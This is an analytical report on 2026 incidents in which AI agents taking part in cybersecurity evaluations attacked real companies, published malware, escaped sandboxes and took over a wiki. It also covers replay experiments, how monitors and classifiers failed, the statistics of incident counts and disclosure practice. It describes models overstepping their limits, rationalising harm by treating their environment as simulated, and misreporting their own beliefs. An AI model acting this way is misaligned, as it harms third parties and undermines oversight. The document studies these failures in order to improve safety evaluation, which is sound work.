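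This makes it unlikely that many contractors openly and repeatedly asked for help with a weapon. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues that meaningful help would take weeks of repeated interaction, which would make a serious attempt easier to find. Even if Sonnet 5 caught only 20% of harmful conversations, and its misses were independent, someone who had 20 such conversations would have about a 1% chance of never being caught. But someone who always split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts could escape detection every time.

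thezvi doubts that repeated interaction is necessary. Someone attempting to build a weapon might be stuck at only one or a few points, so a single conversation could help substantially. In that case, a classifier with 20% recall would miss the person 80% of the time. Neither ai.rud.is nor The Next Web gives a recall figure for Sonnet 5. The prompt may also have missed cases in which an ordinary-looking question received a dangerous answer, because Sonnet 5 read what people wrote, not what the models replied. And ai.rud.is describes the search as covering *retained* transcripts, so any that Anthropic had not kept were out of reach.

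The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the evidence. A random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts showed no misuse, but at 95% confidence up to about 34 of the 378 could still be concerning. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous information, so someone with bad intentions could easily hide among them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. One person could have read the other 348 transcripts in about a week and a half, at ten minutes each, but would still have had to judge the intentions of people who were employed to make malicious-sounding requests.

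## What does one incident say about the model?

An incident proves that a model took a harmful action once, in one situation. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would do the same again, or whether another model would have behaved better. In July 2026, Anthropic blamed its three incidents mainly on the test setup. In September, it found signs of misalignment in the same transcripts. AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Anthropic based its September conclusion largely on experiments in which it restarted the models partway through the incidents and counted what they did.

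### The July reading and the September reading

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. There is a good case for this. The prompts were wrong about internet access and set no limits on where to search. Evaluators often add realistic details to practice networks, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. The models pursued only the hidden string, and they reached the internet through a connection people had left open.

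Anthropic also expressed "cautious optimism", partly because of how its newest model behaved. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was not. The internal research model, the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

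The July report already contained some evidence for a harsher reading. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading its package to the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. By 31 August, Anthropic was describing two problems with the models as well as the operational failure, though it still held that the setup had contributed.

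Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, calls these problems biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew its July claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them on the models' own accounts. In August, AISI had been more cautious about its own incident, writing that it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

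One experiment shows why the model's stated beliefs looked doubtful. Anthropic took the tool results that Mythos 5 had received during its incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real, had described 72% as part of a simulation, and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked the copies directly and nobody had asked the original. Still, the copies could recognise real systems from the same results, so a lack of evidence alone does not explain why the original called most of them simulated.

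Answers to direct questions were also unreliable. When Anthropic paused the Opus 4.7 transcript and asked whether the model was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given this permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that the permission did not extend that far. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told that nobody running the test would read its answer. A reviewer's conclusion about what the model believed could therefore depend on which question they asked.

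### Replaying an incident

A language model's output is partly random, so an incident transcript records only one of many ways the run could have gone. Researchers can explore the others by resampling. They cut the transcript off just before a decision and have the model continue from there, as if the run were still in progress. In longer replays, another language model generates plausible tool results, so that nothing reaches a real system. A grader, also a language model, records whether the model took the action in question. After many replays, the researchers calculate the share in which it did.

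They can then change one thing in the transcript, such as adding a warning, and repeat the process. Everything else the model sees stays the same, so if the share changes by more than chance would explain, the warning is the likely cause. A reviewer who only reads the original transcript can see that the model ignored a warning, but not what it would have done without one.

When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. The behaviour that had encouraged Anthropic in July may therefore have been luck. A single observation could not have ruled this out, because one stop in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

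The table gives the main results for the three models.

| Model and starting point | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research model, where it had stopped | None | Stopped in 5.5% of replays |
| | Real company's name replaced with an invented one | Stopped in 0% |
| | Model's reasoning begun for it with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7, at the real company | None | Acted against the company's site in 69% |
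| | Record added showing a business several years old | Acted in 67% |
| | Notice added that access was not permitted | Acted in 23% |
| | Explicit instruction that access was prohibited | Acted in 0% |
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% |
| | Evidence added that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | One line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route |

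Evidence that access was forbidden changed Opus 4.7's behavior a lot, while evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. This fits the model's reasoning, in which it treated the company as real but part of the exercise. The 69% includes 48% of replays in which the model only read things, which could be public pages or users' data, and 21% in which it tried to change something, get past a login or scan the system. The notice reduced the 21% to 2%. All the percentages are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 replays per condition. If so, the 69% has a 95% interval of about 55% to 80%, and the true rate behind the 0% could be as high as about 6%.

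The Mythos 5 results are more troubling. With the added evidence, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. Only the unambiguous line stopped it from uploading the package as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely.

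### What the replays leave open

Several of these results also support the July reading. An explicit instruction stopped Opus 4.7, and a clear statement of fact stopped Mythos 5's original plan. The research model, when Anthropic gave it a permitted way to end a broken task, gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target down. A better test setup might therefore have prevented all three incidents, even with the same models.

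But instructions can lose their effect over a long run. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last item in its context, and 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An instruction that works just before an attack might do little if it appeared only in the original prompt, 1,800 actions earlier.

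The replays start from a situation the model has already reached, so they don't measure how often incidents happen across all runs. That rate also depends on how many runs reach the situation. If one run in 1,000 of a similar task led Opus 4.7 to a real company, and the model acted against the company in 69% of those runs, as it did in the replays, about seven runs in 10,000 would be affected.

The starting point also includes the model's earlier behaviour. A model that has spent 60 actions planning an attack may continue partly because its notes describe the plan as settled. The result also depends on what the grader counts. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from action 67 in two experiments. It took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays in one experiment, and went ahead in about 77% in the other, which covered only a single turn. Differences between conditions within an experiment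 are more trustworthy than either figure.

### AISI's replays of its own incident

Researchers at AISI used a similar method to study the incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's GitHub project. This second case is useful because AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, so an accidental connection can't explain the incident.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary. They stopped the run when the model was about to submit the malicious code and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results. In separate replays, they asked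 it whether an attack would harm anyone.

After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every replay Järviniemi and colleagues observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 replays (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%).

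Early warnings worked better in Anthropic's replays of this incident. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the chance that Mythos 5 began the attack fell from 83% to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes, before the attack had started, to warn of harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real. Timing may explain much of the difference from AISI's result, since AISI restarted the model after it had prepared the code. In both sets of replays, the model was very hard to stop once it had settled on the attack.

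Other models had similar problems. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning also showed more signs that it suspected an alignment test, so it may have behaved well partly because of the test. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these comparisons because it recognised the simulation too often.

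### Running the whole situation again

A simulated replication starts from the beginning, so the model being tested doesn't see another model's earlier actions. Anthropic simulated a capture-the-flag task and counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system.

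In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, Opus 5 31% and Mythos 5.1 33%. If each model had 150 independent runs, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 is 51 percentage points, give or take about 10, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is two points, give or take 11, which is no basis for ranking them.

The next table adds the other models and a second scenario, in which models could complete ordinary software tasks only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. It also shows how many of the seven affected runs in Anthropic's real incidents came from each model. One of the seven came from the internal research model, for which there is no simulation figure.

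| Model | Affected runs in the real incidents | Severely harmful actions, simulated capture-the-flag | Attempts to leave the sandbox, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1 (early version) | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0 | 33% | 0% |

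Opus 4.7 produced more affected runs than all the other models together, but had one of the lowest rates in the simulated capture-the-flag task. Mythos 5 produced only one affected run, but had by far the highest rate on that task. Results also differed between the two simulations. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it took severely harmful actions in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, although its own chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.

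The absolute rates are hard to interpret, because the automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the setting really was simulated. Anthropic found that in 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, the model seemed to treat everything as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. Some of this disbelief may be justified, because the messages from supposed humans could reveal the simulation.

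A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse or better than it would in the real world, so the rates could be too high or too low. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one. This seems right, since in 2026 Mythos 5 said it was in a simulation while uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI.

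### Why incident counts cannot rank models

Suppose two models have the same number of runs, and one causes four incidents while the other causes none. If both had the same underlying rate, each incident would be equally likely to come from either model, like a coin toss. The chance that all four would come from the same model is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

Equally safe models would therefore produce a split this lopsided one time in eight. Four against none is not enough to conclude that the models differ by the usual standard of p < 0.05. Five against none also falls short, at p = 0.063, but six against none passes, at p = 0.031.

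The calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and that both models had the same number of runs. Opus 4.7's four affected runs all attacked the same company in the same task, so for a comparison across new tasks they are closer to one event against none, which is no evidence of a difference. Anthropic's reports do not break down the 141,006 runs by model. If one of two equally safe models had twice as many runs as the other, four independent incidents would all come from that model 20% of the time. A model with no incidents may also never have been online with an unsolvable task.

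More runs help, but rare events require an enormous number. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates λ₁ and λ₂ at the usual standard, a developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²

runs of each model. For rates of 2 and 4 per 100,000, this comes to about 1.18 million runs per model, in which the developer would expect roughly 24 cases from one and 47 from the other. With 141,006 runs each, it would expect about three and six, and would detect the difference only about one time in six. This is one model being twice as dangerous as another, which most people would want to know about.

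Simulations make the comparison practical because the behaviour is common in them. Fewer than 20 independent runs per model would be enough to distinguish a rate of 82% from one of 31%, but distinguishing 31% from 33% would still take about 8,500 runs per model.

AISI's tests fall in between, because the runs were real and the unsanctioned actions were fairly common. Mythos 5 had nine affected runs out of 43, and the six other models together had one out of 79. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the runs were independent and all the models equally likely to misbehave, the chance of Mythos 5 having at least nine of the ten affected runs would be about 3 in 10,000.

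The runs were not fully independent, because later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. If Mythos 5's nine runs amounted to only four independent cases, compared with one for the other models, the chance would rise to about 6%. The AISI data are therefore some evidence that Mythos 5 is worse than the others, but weaker evidence than the raw counts suggest.

### Choosing the comparison after seeing the result

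Statistical tests assume that the researcher chose the comparison before looking at the data. If four independent incidents occur across ten equally safe models with equal numbers of runs, then about half the time at least one model will have two or more incidents and at least seven will have none. A researcher who then compares the worst model with one that had no incidents is testing a difference they picked because it was large.

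The pattern Anthropic suggested in July, that models were improving, was a choice of this kind. If exactly one of three models stops for reasons unrelated to its age, it will be the newest a third of the time. If the oldest had stopped instead, nobody would have proposed that models were improving. The incident discovered in August did not fit the pattern well either. The early version of Opus 4.6 was older than the other three models, yet it tried to abort its task eight times. It did so because its target was unreachable, not out of concern for a real company.

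The same problem affects the choice of where to restart a transcript. Anthropic also ran other models from points just before each harmful decision. The model that produced the transcript did worst, or close to worst, in all three cases. Mythos 5 held back in only about 23% of replays of its own decision, compared with more than half for every other model. Part of the gap may be a real difference between the models, but Anthropic picked these moments because the original model had gone wrong there, and that usually makes the original model look worse than the others.

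Selection can also favour a model. Anthropic tested nine models at the point where the research model had stopped, and chose that point because the research model had behaved well there. The research model stopped in 5.5% of replays, the second-highest rate after Mythos 5.1 at about 14%. Mythos 5 stopped in under 1%, and the other six, including Opus 5, never did. Because of how Anthropic chose the point, the research model's high rank may not support the July optimism.

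Rankings can reverse between transcripts. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in the research model's. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models attacked in 0% to 13% of replays from a point where Mythos 5 attacked in 83%. The difference is very large, but it comes from one moment in one of Mythos 5's own failures.

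The simulated capture-the-flag task has a milder form of this bias, because Anthropic designed it to reproduce the behaviour seen in the incidents. Mythos 5 had both published malicious packages and deceived code reviewers. Another Anthropic test scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with lower scores being better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, which was better than several older models that averaged more than 5.

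A table of eight models also gives 28 pairs to compare. If all eight were equally safe, we would expect one or two pairs to differ at the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. The gap between Opus 4.7 at 22% and Mythos 5.1 at 33% has a p-value of about 0.03, which would look like evidence that newer models are getting worse if someone had picked out that pair. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of pairs, giving about 0.002. That gap doesn't meet the stricter threshold, but the gap between Mythos 5 and every other model easily does.

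To test the remaining suspicion about Mythos 5 properly, a developer would have to choose the models, the scenarios and the definition of harm before running anything, and use scenarios that weren't based on Mythos 5's incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues partly did this with 100 varied scenarios that measure whether a model will carry out a software supply-chain attack on people unrelated to its task. They tested eight models and found that models other than Mythos 5 also carried out such attacks. The scenarios still start from the kind of attack that Mythos 5 attempted, but they are much better evidence about a model than replaying its worst decision 100 times.

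## What must a published review state for others to judge it?

Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's search because the developer holds the logs, so they have to judge the result from the published account. How much that account must contain depends on what it claims. Kirgis and colleagues note that a safety analysis may need only a few identified incidents, since people can check rare cases by hand. A few confirmed transcripts can prove that a model attacked a real company, but they cannot show how often this happens or rule out other cases.

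### Eight items to look for

A review that gives a total or a rate should state:

1. How the reviewers chose the runs, and which runs they left out. Anthropic's fourth incident was in transcripts that its July search had not included.
2. The exposure. The rate that six affected runs imply depends on how many runs were online with an unsolvable task.
3. The behaviour sought, as the reviewers defined it before the search. If they settle the definition afterwards, they can fit it to the cases they happened to find.
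4. Each stage of the search, with the number of transcripts that went in, the number of flags and the number that people read. This shows where a case could have dropped out.
5. Evidence of recall, such as the share of planted cases that the search found. Without it, the count is only a minimum.
6. Separate counts of affected runs, tasks and incidents, because several runs of one task may not be independent evidence.
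7. The severity scale, including the level below which the reviewers left cases out of the total.
8. Who checked the result, what they could see, and who set the limits of their work.

The table applies this list to Anthropic's reports of 30 July and 9 September, OpenAI's technical report of 26 August on the Hugging Face attack, and AISI's summary of 4 August. The OpenAI column covers the company's account of the attack and its response, not the later chapters on alignment and planned changes. OpenAI was reconstructing a known attack rather than searching an archive for unknown ones, so some items fit its report only loosely. AISI also published a technical report with a full list of its cases, which runs to 35 pages according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

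| Item | Anthropic, July | Anthropic, September | OpenAI, August | AISI, August (summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of runs | Partly: runs that could have had internet access; no period or list of models | Partly: broad categories, and the set missed in July | Partly: one attack and related activity since May | Yes: all runs of one evaluation |
| Exposure | Partly: an upper limit of 141,006 | No | Partly: network rules varied by workload | Yes: every run was online |
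| Definition before the search | Partly: internet access from sealed tests | Partly: signs of internet access | Does not apply | Partly: actions beyond the scope of the test |
| Stages and flag counts | No | Partly: 481 million, then 9.2 million | Partly: dated alerts and responses | Partly: methods, but no flag counts |
| Evidence of recall | No | Partly: found the four known incidents again | Partly: describes warnings that staff had missed | No |
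| Runs, tasks and incidents | Yes: 6, 3 and 3 | Yes: 7, 4 and 4 | Partly: lists the systems affected | Partly: 10 runs and 19 actions; tasks unclear |
| Severity scale | No | Partly: ratings of the models, but no cut-off | Partly: effects on each system | Partly: an assessment of each action, but no scale |
| Outside check | No: METR review under discussion | Partly: METR investigation agreed | Yes, with limits | No: METR review planned |

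AISI does best on the first two items, largely because it had only 122 runs to describe. Its summary is less clear about tasks, referring first to a single challenge that AISI ran 122 times and later to a comparison of two simulated networks. The technical report, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, refers to two challenges. To allow for repeated runs of the same task, a reader needs to know how many runs each challenge had and which challenge the ten affected runs came from.

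Anthropic is clearest about its counts. In September it also gave three of the models colour ratings from green to red, which it called subjective. Anthropic reported no other cases of "similar or worse severity", but the ratings don't help a reader work out which less severe cases it left out, because they describe how worrying each model's reasoning was rather than how much damage it did.

Evidence of recall is the weakest item in all four accounts. Adding up the scores would be misleading because the items are not equally important. A reader can still judge how serious the incidents were from their descriptions if a review has no severity scale, but nobody outside the company can calculate how often a model attacks when it has the chance if the review leaves out the exposure.

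### Speed against completeness

Anthropic published its first report seven days after it began searching. AISI published its summary and full technical report together, seven days after its security alert. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection. OpenAI published a fuller account after 36 days, and Anthropic did so after 41.

Because Anthropic worked quickly, its July report gave an incomplete count and an explanation of the models' behaviour that Anthropic later withdrew. Both mistakes made the report more reassuring than it should have been.

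Anthropic could have avoided these problems without delaying publication. A count of confirmed incidents normally only rises as reviewers search further, so Anthropic could safely have reported "at least three". An explanation can turn out to be entirely wrong, and Anthropic did not need one to warn others. It could have described the events without claiming to know what the models believed, as AISI did.

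A delay until September would probably have made little difference to the affected organisations, because Anthropic had begun notifying them on 27 July. But other developers would have waited six more weeks to learn that a supposedly sealed test environment had been open for months, and some of them may have been running similar tests in the meantime. This is a strong reason to publish early, even with an incomplete count.

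Taking more time does not guarantee an accurate figure. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5's malicious package had been online for roughly an hour. In September it changed the figure to about 90 minutes, and a day later corrected that to less than an hour.

A company that waits to publish may also never do so. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees had known for weeks about the takeover of the German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters revealed it. The company then said that such incidents called for more openness, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

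Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that revising an account is a failure of public reporting only if the organisation does it silently. A dated correction preserves what the organisation knew at the time and shows what has changed. Anthropic's correction in September meets this standard because it gives both the old details and the new ones. An early report could also list the sets of logs that nobody has searched yet, to show readers where the count is most likely to rise.

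### The complaint that companies grade themselves

Casar (2026) publicly criticized Anthropic's review in a follow-up letter to the company. He argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and points out that the company began looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Anthropic's own staff found the incidents within about a day of starting, which shows that the company was able to find them, but not that it would have looked without OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident, which Anthropic announced a week after the letter, supports Casar's point because it had gone unnoticed for longer than the other three.

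Tests that Anthropic published in September also support him in part. The company applied a newer monitoring system, which reviews transcripts after the event, to the three July incidents. The system would have caught two of them, one only because the model had written about the harm it caused. In the Mythos 5 run, the system flagged about 1% of actions, too few to trigger an alarm, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the commands and their results, the system flagged about 50%. A developer could therefore run a monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have someone investigate large differences.

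Casar also objects to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attacks. He says nobody outside the company can evaluate this assertion while Anthropic withholds the logs. Anthropic's later figures make the assurance more credible but less useful. Its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. The classifiers would have prevented the attacks by stopping the tests themselves, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity evaluations.

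A more selective safeguard, the classifier Anthropic uses to block dangerous actions by its coding agent, did less well. It would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Outsiders can check the Mythos 5 figure because that transcript is public. Anthropic said in July that it could not yet release the other transcripts because it had to protect the affected organisations. That concern is reasonable, but an independent reviewer could examine the transcripts in confidence.

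Several of Casar's questions match items on the list above. He asked what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He writes that Anthropic's reply of 24 August did not fully answer either question. On the same day, Casar (2026) complained to OpenAI that it had not released its logs.

### What Anthropic changed

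By the time Casar sent his letter, Anthropic had already announced several changes. It had built a classifier that checks running evaluations for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also extended its after-the-fact review of transcripts to most other internal use of its agents.

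Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should also let the model try to break out, under close supervision and without internet access, and confirm that the task has a solution. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the sandbox is faulty and the model finds an open connection, the instruction still applies even though the claim would be false.

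These measures largely answer the criticism that Anthropic would not have noticed such an attack. But they do not let anyone outside Anthropic check its count, so the agreement with METR is important.

### What outside reviewers can see

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety reports before the incidents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared other materials and an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine work, so METR could assess what the public version left out. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

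METR (2026) also received non-public material for its review of the section on the dangers of automating research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR published an original and an updated review, and recommends the original because it assesses the section as Anthropic first submitted it. In both projects, METR judged an argument that Anthropic had written. A reviewer needs access to the logs to find incidents that Anthropic doesn't know about.

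The terms of a review can also limit the period it covers. The pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, between 16 February and 16 March. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful in any review because readers learn whether the hidden material would change the result. But Anthropic's four incidents took place in January and from April onwards, so even a perfect search of that month's logs would have found none of them.

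The limits were tighter in the Hugging Face case. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis could cover that week in great detail. But OpenAI's own report traces the agents' message board back to May, and staff had noticed unauthorised internet access by about 26 May. Because of the period OpenAI chose, the outside analysis was not an independent check on how the company handled those early warnings or how it responded after 13 July.

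Outsiders with no access can sometimes find unintended actions too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. They could do this because the agents had left public traces, which a break-in to a private database usually doesn't leave.

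The METR agreement that Anthropic announced in September is broader than these earlier arrangements because METR can look beyond the period of the incidents. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, although both sides must agree to any extension. In July, Anthropic said METR's review would include sampling access to the models, which would let METR repeat the replay experiments. The September announcement does not mention sampling access, but it does not list everything METR can access.

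Network logs may matter even more for the count because they are a separate record of connections. Casar asked whether anyone had collected them and who was responsible for reading them. If nobody kept them, METR will have to rely mainly on the same transcripts that Anthropic searched.

### Live monitoring and later review

Live monitoring can prevent harm that a later review could only discover. If a monitor had ended the Mythos 5 run at the first unexpected connection, at about action 30, no outside system would have installed the malicious package. AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

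An alert does not stop unintended actions if people let the run continue. On 27 June, one of OpenAI's security tools detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were using an internal software server as a message board, but the on-call team advised no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the server had failed, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, added restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Anthropic's classifier avoids this problem by ending the task automatically.

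Automatic stopping requires a very low rate of false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will end 63% of harmless runs that last 1,000 actions. Keeping that share to 1% requires a rate of no more than about one false flag in 100,000 actions. The monitor doesn't need to recognise every harmful action. In the Opus 4.7 run, about 95 actions separated the start of the attack from the deletion of a user's account. If its misses were independent, a monitor that caught only one attack action in 20 would have had a 99% chance of stopping the run before the deletion. The misses would not be independent if the model's reasoning misled the monitor in the same way every time.

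A later review is better for counting than a live monitor. Reviewers can apply a new definition to old logs, as Anthropic did when it measured biased reasoning, which it had not tracked closely before the incidents. They can also correct a scanner and rerun it. A live monitor records only what its designers set it to detect at the time, and if it stops a run, the later evidence is lost. If a monitor had stopped Mythos 5 at action 30, Anthropic would have recorded an unexpected connection and might never have learned that the model would publish malware.

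This makes counts from before and after August 2026 hard to compare. If Anthropic finds no successful attacks in its next 100,000 evaluation runs, its models may have improved, its sandboxes may be properly sealed, or the classifier may have ended the dangerous runs early. A review of runs with live monitoring should therefore also state how many runs the monitor ended, at what point, and how many of those stops people confirmed as correct. Researchers could continue some stopped runs in a simulation to estimate what the model would have done.

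### Keeping logs and reporting incidents

These reviews were possible only because the developers had kept their logs. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so deleting transcripts after six months would have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked. Keeping them for a year would have been enough. The logs also have to be reasonably complete. Kirgis and colleagues recommend storing the model's answer along with the grader's input, rubric and decision.

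The practices Anthropic published for outside evaluators cover isolation, checks before a run, task scope and live monitoring. They don't specify how long to keep logs, and they don't require evaluators to report how many runs they carried out. Both requirements would be easy to add, and readers can't calculate a rate without the number of runs.

Disclosure has been largely voluntary in these cases. After the wiki incident, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria will be most useful if the companies publish them before the next incident, because outsiders can then check whether a company followed its own rules.

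In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) warned that changes at the company would make abuse harder to detect and similar investigations harder to carry out. He called for mandatory independent audits under his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. An auditor with legal powers could choose which period to review and ask for logs that a company would rather not share. Those logs would still have to exist, so the law would also have to require companies to keep records.
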